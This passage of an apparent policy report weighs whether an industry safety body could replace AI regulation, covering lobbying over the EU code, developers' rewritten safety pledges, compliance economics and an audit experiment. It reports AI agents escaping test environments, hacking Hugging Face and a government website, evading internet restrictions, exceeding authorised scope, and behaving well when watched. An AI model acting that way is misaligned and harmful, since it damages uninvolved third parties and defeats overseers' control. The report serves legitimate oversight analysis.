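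Developers had more access than the other participants, including workshops with the chairs that were closed to everyone else. According to Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, leading American companies also had private meetings, and towards the end only they could see the latest version of the text. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl drew on interviews and lobbying papers in *Coded for Privileged Access* to argue that technology companies had weakened the rules. Euronews (2025) reported their conclusion that the companies "enjoyed structural advantages", and also that the US government had sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. The two groups later alleged that consultancies helping the Commission draft the Code had conflicts of interest, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI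 Code*.

Access doesn't prove influence, so it helps to look at what changed. Opponents wanted fewer obligations, and *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, criticised the second draft as overly prescriptive and possibly dangerous. In the best-documented change, the drafters left risks to fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination, off the list that every developer had to assess. Human rights groups attacked this as "downgrading" those rights.

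The drafters said that developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the companies that build products on it should answer for violations of rights. In *EU's General-Purpose AI Code*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the final version as a compromise. Fundamental rights stayed off the compulsory list of risks, but developers must draw up their own list of further risks, using a broad set of factors. Developers therefore have more say over whether to examine discrimination than they have over risks on the compulsory list.

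On this subject the Code became weaker than rights groups wanted, but companies didn't necessarily cause the change. The drafters' argument is reasonable, and they could have reached it without lobbying. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that developers had "obtained important concessions" and that he and his colleagues had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports an ongoing inquiry into another possible weakness, gaps between the Act and the Code, including on energy reporting.

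There is little sign of exclusion in the drafting of the Code. The opponents wanted lighter duties, which would also have helped smaller developers. They had bargaining power partly because the Code was voluntary, and a text that no leading developer would sign would have been of little use to the Commission. SAFA's founders would have more control, since they would choose who writes the text as well as whether to sign it.

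### Why companies have to take part

The best argument for letting companies help write standards is that outsiders may not know enough to write a workable test. A developer knows how an unreleased model behaves, which safeguards have failed and how much a test costs to run. If companies were excluded, outsiders might unintentionally write a test that no company can carry out, or one that a dangerous model passes easily.

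James had played a leading role in writing the part of the boiler code that he later helped to use against Hydrolevel. ASME would have had trouble finding anyone who knew more about the subject or had a stronger reason to misuse that knowledge. Rivalry can also be useful, because a competitor has good reason to look for faults that a manufacturer would rather ignore. The steel companies could have presented their evidence about fires without packing the meeting. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said that giving a standards body accurate information about a competitor's safety problems is generally lawful.

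Companies can provide data, explain why a test won't work and object to a draft in public, while people with no stake in the result decide what goes into the standard. Hoke, a lawyer for a society of civil engineers, defends a less demanding rule under which members may have a stake as long as the committee is balanced and everyone discloses their interests. JTC 21 doesn't meet the disclosure condition, because consultants needn't say publicly who is paying them.

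Outsiders also lack knowledge partly because of how standards bodies work. One expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the committee's documents. The EU helps by funding groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests. The European trade union body, for example, receives about €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, most of which is not about AI. More money and earlier access would help these groups judge a draft, but they still couldn't check how an unreleased model behaves unless its developer allowed independent testing.

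After it lost the Hydrolevel case, ASME began requiring at least five people to review every interpretation of its codes. It also began publishing a monthly set of replies to unusual questions. SAFA could copy both practices without losing any expertise. This would make it much harder to issue a private ruling like Hardin's, but it wouldn't help against a weak standard if all five reviewers worked for companies that preferred it.

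## Have frontier developers kept the safety promises they wrote themselves?

Nobody outside SAFA could make its members follow a standard they had come to regret. Much the same has been true of the developers' own safety promises since 2023, so their record on those promises is the closest available test of how such standards would work. That record includes rewritten promises as well as broken ones, because a company can change a promise before it becomes inconvenient.

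### The promises in order

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Cohere, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, ways to recognise AI-generated content, public reports on each model's abilities and limits, and research on social risks and on problems such as climate change.

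The promises were narrower than they sounded, because the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied those about particular models only to models more powerful overall than any already released. Read literally, they did not commit a company to testing a new model that merely equalled GPT-4. That September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model. The companies also said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues took effect, so they were not offering a permanent alternative to law.

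Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in the same month as the first commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum lets members exchange information about risks and publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice. Membership does not commit a company to handling any model in a particular way.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the three founders of SAFA. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk, keep its models below them, and publish a safety framework explaining how. Each also promised not to develop or release a model it could not keep below the thresholds. This is the closest the industry has come to a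 common rule for stopping, although each company chose its own thresholds.

Some developers already had frameworks by then. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and calls it the first of its kind. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. These documents contain the most detailed promises, and each company can amend its own. Anthropic welcomed the Seoul commitments but said governments needed to enforce the transparency of such plans.

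On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an accord with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes its four points: internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, staff with enough authority to act on the results, outside assessment, and an independent board committee to review progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. When he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to treat a broken public promise as deception.

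The signatories agreed to deadlines for the accord when they met officials on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it would introduce controls against models unexpectedly entering outside systems. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, but each company will write its own minimum standards and hire its own auditor, and the board review is only an aim.

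### Scores for the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. For the promise to protect model weights, for instance, they asked separately whether the company had cybersecurity practices for its weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

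Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Since about half the final answers were yes, two people guessing yes at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Scoring the commitments therefore required a lot of judgement.

The average score was 53%. SAFA's three founders scored highest, with OpenAI at 83.3%, Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. Even OpenAI could show that it had kept only 25 of its 30 promises.

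The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Some may have had good security but chosen not to describe it, since details can help a thief. That can't fully explain the low scores, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half the companies made no models that generate either and received the points automatically.

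Few companies could show that they had kept the promises most relevant to catastrophic risk. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for every danger on the White House's list. They were also the only ones to show that they had given the government non-public information, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, which would be encouraging for SAFA, or it may have attracted companies that would have scored well anyway. The study can't separate these explanations, because the Forum's six members were also leading developers with the staff to publish long safety documents, and all six had signed the commitments in the first round.

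Vague wording also made some promises hard to break. The companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams and to protect children, without saying what would count as doing either. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the promise. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. SAFA reportedly plans to spell out what earlier promises require in practice. That would reduce the vagueness, but it would not provide a way to monitor whether companies do what they said, which the researchers considered the main omission.

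### The 2026 safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent and harsher assessment. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' survey answers. The Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technologies such as AI, published the grades in July, based on evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
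|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Existential safety here means preparing for models so capable that people might lose control of them. The published frameworks did better, but the panel found that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. The panel urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also found that Google DeepMind had left unclear which body could stop a release without top executives' agreement.

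The panel judged companies against its own idea of good practice, so a low grade does not mean a company broke a promise. The experts also chose their own weights, and one of them, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, which left the panel with less evidence about them. Mistral, which lets anyone download its models, told AFP that the method did not suit its approach (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

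Even so, the index contains evidence of one fairly clear breach. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had not published a framework, and it told Mistral to publish a full one. The Seoul text sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

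### What public documents can't show

A scorer who relies on public documents will give a zero to a company that guards its model weights well without disclosing it, and full marks to one that publishes an excellent policy and ignores it. The second error matters more to anyone deciding whether to do without a law.

OpenAI, which had the highest score in the 2025 study, shows how large the gap can be. In September 2026, as Duball recounts, The New York Times reported from internal emails that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Executives had pressed for faster model testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. Researchers and customers could not have discovered this by reading OpenAI's published policies.

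Scores also don't measure whether a promise changed anything. Every company in the 2025 study reported what its models could do, but companies normally advertise a new product's abilities anyway. None had clearly supported projects to help the public understand the technology and its limits. As in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, companies did best on the promises that required the least from them.

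### How OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their promises

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, stating that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The argument for such a clause is that withholding a dangerous capability protects fewer people once it is available elsewhere.

OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions do constrain OpenAI, and the public announcement is especially useful. But while it was losing customers to the competitor, OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the other conditions.

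In its original policy, Anthropic made the more basic promise to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. It removed this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

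That argument may well be right about a single company pausing alone. But it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge without any assurance that others would follow. By 2026, its models were much closer to the point where the pledge might constrain the company. Anthropic added regular public reports on risk and plans for future safety work, and the Future of Life Institute credited it with a commitment to outside audits. The public therefore got more information about Anthropic's models, but lost the firmest assurance about how the company would act on it.

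The index found that all four companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pledge depend on competitors. The panel called this "moving goalposts". One member, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of planning to release systems even when that was "demonstrably unsafe". His accusation goes further than OpenAI's clause, which rules out adjustments that meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

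None of these changes broke the companies' frameworks, because each company had kept the right to amend its own text. The changes are harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, under which a company that can't keep a model's risk below its threshold is supposed to stop, whatever its rivals do. But the company can still comply by raising the threshold, since companies also set their own thresholds under the commitments.

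One of the six requirements a standard must meet to replace a law is that no company bound by it can loosen it alone. The safety frameworks fail this requirement completely, because each developer can loosen its own. A shared SAFA standard would be somewhat better, because Anthropic would need Google and OpenAI to agree to any change. But in this case all three had weakened the same kind of promise, so they might have agreed to weaken the shared standard too.

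### The pauses of 2026

In some ways, the developers behaved better in 2026 than their revised safety standards required. In early April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations because the model could find security weaknesses. The US government did not restrict the company's models until June.

OpenAI held back some of its work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Reuters, the company said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had also stopped some of its training for two weeks. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security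 efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. This time it also paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools, the Press Trust of India reported. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

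These decisions cost money because delaying a leading model gives customers time to go to a competitor, and expensive computers may be used less while training stops. The decisions are good evidence that developers will not always put a release before safety.

They are weaker evidence that the developers would behave the same way without outside pressure. By the end of September, OpenAI faced a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic was warning prospective shareholders about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Both companies had reason to worry about courts and legislators as well as the risks of their own models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #77*, an AI safety newsletter, that some of the year's other delays, such as the limited first release of GPT-5.6, came at the government's request.

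The restraint was also fairly short. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, part of his weekly survey of the field. A short delay may be enough if engineers can fix the fault, but it is difficult for outsiders that the company that found the fault also decided when it was fixed.

### When agents left their test environments

The worst failures of 2026 happened inside the companies, before any model reached a customer. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. The July attack on Hugging Face was the largest known case. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

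These incidents show that a developer can harm a third party while following its own testing policy. Neither Hugging Face nor the other victims had agreed to take part in the evaluations. The incidents don't show that the companies were indifferent to safety, since evaluating hacking ability is itself a safety measure.

OpenAI's handling of a breach in Australia is harder to excuse. In June, a prototype model seeking access to a health statistics portal got past its restrictions and into a section of a government website that held private files. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not alert the Australian government until September. OpenAI then sent the warning to a general email inbox that staff check only once a day.

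If OpenAI did not discover the breach until late summer, its monitoring failed for months. If it knew earlier, it left a government unaware that someone else's software had been inside the government's private files. The choice of inbox matters less, but it suggests that OpenAI had no working procedure for telling a foreign government about an intrusion, even though setting one up would have taken very little effort.

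### The offer of embedded evaluators

Incidents like these strengthened the case for letting outsiders watch models during development. Outside evaluators traditionally tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. A model might cause damage while employees are using it internally, or behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model, and nobody can judge those procedures by testing the model alone.

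An embedded evaluator works inside the company and follows a model through its development. In September Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

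The programme gives outsiders more access than they had before. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at training, testing and internal use. OpenAI also agreed that Apollo may publish the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can learn what the evaluators could not examine.

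But the evaluators don't have the same access as employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, and they may publish their findings only after OpenAI has removed confidential information.

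Some of these limits are reasonable, because evaluators who see everything could leak trade secrets or security details. The restriction on conversations is more damaging, because evaluators need to hear from employees who think management has overlooked a danger, and few such employees will speak freely if the company knows about the meeting. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

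OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety, and they later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak is not a neutral witness, since OpenAI fired him, but the terms that Apollo published support his complaint about access.

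Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord calls only for outside assessment, which is much easier to provide than employee-level access. If SAFA adopted a similarly modest requirement, a company could likewise use it to justify doing less than it had voluntarily promised.

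### Which of these acts had the companies promised?

| Conduct in 2026 | What the written promises required |
|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra in August | Probably required by its framework |
| Anthropic pauses risky tests and training | Not clearly required after February |
| OpenAI pauses tool use and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Not clearly required |
| OpenAI admits embedded evaluators | Promised by Altman, with broader access than OpenAI gave |
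| Agents attack outside systems during tests | No specific promise to prevent this until the accord |
| OpenAI warns Australia months later | No deadline for telling a victim |

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are the best example of a written promise affecting what a developer does. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability, and also during development for a model at the "Critical" level. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, this requirement gave managers a reason to restrict the work before release.

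GPT-6.1 Astra had a different kind of fault. It went beyond what its users had authorised, which a model can do without becoming more capable, and OpenAI's levels mainly measure capability. OpenAI made a good decision in shelving the model anyway, but its framework is a poor substitute for a rule, because a different manager could have released the model without clearly breaking the company's word.

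The promises that covered the failures were too general to determine whether the companies had broken them. The 2023 commitments were mainly about testing products before release, so they did little to address tests that were themselves dangerous. The companies had also promised in 2023 to share information about risks with governments, and in Seoul to be "appropriately transparent" to them. OpenAI could claim to have done both with an email in September. The accord's milestone on unexpected access to outside systems now addresses the gap on dangerous tests, after the attacks exposed it. The milestones set on 3 December include no deadline for telling a victim.

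OpenAI said in September that it would resume the paused training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. The accord's signatories have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. These auditors could check that kind of judgement if the companies let them examine models in training and publish their findings.

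## When does an industry standard hold, and when does it weaken?

Frontier developers gave up sales for safety several times in 2026, but they had already removed or qualified their promises to do so even if competitors carried on. A shared standard could help, because each member would know the others had accepted the same limits. But a member that could gain a great deal by ignoring the standard would still need a reason to follow it.

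### Why a developer might want to be bound

Suppose two developers have each finished a new model and are considering delaying its release by a month for more safety work. The figures in this example are invented. Waiting costs a company $0.5 billion in postponed revenue. If only one company waits, the other takes $2.5 billion of its business. If both wait, each avoids a risk of accidents, lawsuits and frightened customers that it values at $1 billion. One company waiting alone does not reduce that risk.

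| | Competitor waits | Competitor releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | Gains $0.5 billion | Loses $3 billion |
| Company releases | Gains $2.5 billion | No change |

Each company would prefer that both wait rather than both release. But whatever its competitor does, it earns more by releasing, so without an agreement neither waits. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company facing it can sincerely ask for a limit that it would never adopt alone. When Amodei published an essay in September calling for the industry to slow down, Altman and xAI's Elon Musk supported him, ETV Bharat reported. Their support is weak evidence because it didn't commit them to anything, but it is what we would expect from companies that would slow down only if their competitors did too.

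Signing an agreement doesn't remove the temptation to break it. If the competitor keeps the agreement, a company gains $2.5 billion by breaking it and $0.5 billion by keeping it, so keeping it costs the company $2 billion.

### The condition for keeping the bargain

A company that cares only about money will comply with a standard if

p(F + qR) ≥ C

This condition adds the threat of regulation to the requirement that a breach must cost more than compliance. Here *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty, and *q* is how much a detected breach raises the probability of regulation. *R* is what the regulation would cost the company, and *C* is the cost of complying, including lost sales.

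Suppose *C* is the $2 billion from the example and, again for illustration, *F* is $0.5 billion, *q* is 0.2 and *R* is $10 billion. A detected breach then costs the company $0.5 billion in penalties and, on average, another $2 billion in regulation.

| Chance of detection | Threat of regulation | Expected cost of a breach | Does the company comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | $1.25 billion | No |
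| 90% | Yes | $2.25 billion | Yes |
| 90% | No | $0.45 billion | No |

With the threat of regulation, the company complies once the chance of detection reaches 80%. Without that threat, it would break the standard even if it were certain to be caught, because the penalty is only a quarter of what it gains by doing so. In this example, the government provides four-fifths of the deterrent before it passes any law.

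That deterrent depends on how likely legislators already are to act. If they will never act, a breach can't make a law more likely, so *q* is zero, and it is close to zero if they have already decided to act. The threat works best when a law is possible but not certain. It also works only if legislators hear about the breach, so a standards body that handles breaches confidentially gives up most of the deterrent.

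*R* also differs between companies. OpenAI has asked for mandatory national rules, and if it means that, the prospect of them won't worry it much. But a company can want a well-designed law and still fear an improvised one, like the export-control order that froze Anthropic's best models overnight in June.

The condition leaves out conscience, which matters in companies whose founders say their product could be catastrophic. Managers who would rather not release a dangerous model behave as if *C* were lower. *C* is low for every company when a requirement is cheap to meet. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* considers low cost as one explanation for the spread of voluntary environmental programmes. Pollution may be a sign of inefficient production, so a company that reduces it may also save money. Compliance with a requirement that saves money is no evidence that a company would comply with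 an expensive one.

### How consent lowers the level

The same condition determines how long a delay each company will tolerate. Suppose the expected cost of a breach is $2.25 billion for each of three member companies. A company that loses $187.5 million for every week of delay will wait up to 12 weeks, one that loses $375 million will wait up to 6, and one that loses $1.125 billion will wait up to 2.

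If the standard needs unanimous consent, the delay will be 2 weeks. The company with the most to lose from waiting sets the length of the delay for all of them, and that may well be the company under the most pressure to release too early. The others can wait longer, but they would be doing so alone.

Two of the three companies can accept 6 weeks, so a majority would vote for it. The third must then comply at a loss, break the standard or resign. If it resigns, the other two face a competitor with no limit, so each week of delay costs them more. The company that would have waited 6 weeks may now accept only 3. Majority voting can therefore produce a stricter standard that binds fewer companies and may not stay strict for long.

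An independent board could set the level of the standard without asking the members, but they could still leave. The board would have to discourage them from leaving, for instance with a long notice period during which the standard continues to apply. Large customers and insurers could also demand proof of membership, although competitors who jointly organised such pressure would risk an antitrust suit.

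If changing the standard requires every member's consent, a single member can stop the others from loosening it, but also from replacing a test that newer models have made useless. A better rule would let a majority tighten the standard and require unanimity to loosen it. Even this rule protects the public only if at least one member objects to loosening.

### What the threat of law achieves

Economists have studied this threat mostly in environmental policy. In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli modelled agreements that polluters join to avoid possible legislation. They noted that such agreements can cost less than a law because companies have more freedom in how they comply. They considered whether these agreements help or harm environmental protection in a later article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental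 Protection?* (1998).

Whether a voluntary standard is a good deal for the public depends partly on how likely a law was to pass. If a law would cost a company $10 billion and has a 20% chance of passing, the company expects to lose $2 billion, so it will accept voluntary measures that cost up to that much. If flexibility halves the cost of achieving the same result, $2 billion buys 40% of the protection the law would have given. The public then gets 40% of the protection for certain instead of a 20% chance of all of it, which is a good deal. It would be a bad deal if the law had an 80% chance of passing and the company still negotiated measures costing only $2 billion.

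An agreement across an industry is more complicated than one between a single company and a government, because each company hopes the others will do the work. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) modelled an industry that had to reach a joint pollution target or face a tax. It found that some companies had a reason to take part even though the rest benefited without contributing.

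That result is encouraging for SAFA, whose three founders might accept costs while Meta did not. But it relies on three factories being able to make up for a fourth that does nothing by cutting their own emissions further than planned. However careful three AI developers are, they can't offset the harm if a fourth releases a model able to help someone build a biological weapon.

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to the threat of regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, used membership of conservation groups to measure how likely regulation was. As membership rose, companies released less toxic pollution. The measure is indirect, because members of these groups can also put pressure on companies in other ways. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists such pressures as boycotts,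 lawsuits, protests that hold up permits, and difficulty in hiring good staff. Some of these would hurt AI developers too, since they need permits for data centres and compete for a small number of researchers.

Maxwell and his co-authors also explained how companies can use self-regulation to prevent a law. Organising a political campaign is expensive, so if companies voluntarily give campaigners enough of what they want, the remaining gain from a law is no longer worth the expense.

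Suppose the public values a law at 10 points, a campaign to win it would take effort worth 4 points, and companies offer a standard worth 7. A successful campaign would leave the public with 6 points, so both sides gain if it accepts the standard. But the companies could later weaken the standard to just over 6 points without making a campaign worthwhile. If they weakened it to 3, a campaign would be worthwhile again, but only if people found out, so companies can weaken the standard further when they do it in secret.

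Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, is more pessimistic. Lyon argued that governments may use voluntary programmes as weak tools when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible, whereas earlier papers had treated them as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. Companies have little to fear from refusing to join such a programme. SAFA's history fits this description rather well, since the plan for a private body went ahead after the White House order stalled.

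### Official surveillance and the power to expel

Threatening a future law is different from enforcing an existing one. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied whether companies kept their promises to police themselves. Companies were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment.

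The second finding complicates the case for threats, because a company that promises something only to escape punishment may do just enough to look cooperative. Inspecting every company in the industry closely is less likely to have that effect, since no company can avoid inspection by making a promise. Short and Toffel also found that companies with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through on their promises. They concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters.

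Governments can weaken surveillance by offering less of it as a reward for joining a voluntary programme. The EPA said of one such programme that companies would get neither extra scrutiny for staying out nor any relief for joining. As Innes and Sam (2008) point out, the agency's later Performance Track programme offered participants less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. Faster reviews make joining more attractive at little risk, but less frequent reporting reduces the chance of catching a participant that stops keeping its commitments.

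Expulsion is the heaviest penalty many private bodies can impose. It hurts a company if membership is valuable, for example because hospitals won't buy a model without the body's certificate. But it also hurts the body, especially a small one. An association of 200 companies can expel one and continue much as before, while SAFA would lose a third of its founding members, and its standard would no longer bind the company that had just broken it. Members would know this, so the threat would not be very credible. Even the chemical industry's much larger association had never expelled a member when King and Lenox studied it.

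Smaller penalties are easier to use. SAFA could withdraw its certificate from one model while keeping the developer bound by the standard, or take a deposit from each member and keep part of it after a breach. An auditor would still have to report the breach first.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required factories with the potential to pollute heavily to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

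The system had sensible safeguards on paper, but the factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator certified the auditors, who needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

Nobody involved trusted the audit results. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors were apparently skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

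The researchers took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under a new system for two years. The other 240 continued as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory couldn't look for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
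- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

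Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some factories still under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. They could then compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution.

The legal limit for particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met it, with 73% in a narrow band just below the limit. The backchecks found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

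The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the factory wasn't paying them. The change therefore came from their incentives rather than from better auditors joining the new system.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system than at those under the old one, mostly because they polluted water less. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they thought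 the extreme readings were probably genuine.

Most factories hardly changed in response to honest audits. The dirtiest ones made almost all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator's penalties explain why, because the dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a factory was less than 50% over a limit, but in more than 70% when a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

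The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomly assigned it separately. The experiment also lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to bribe the people who checked them. The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300.

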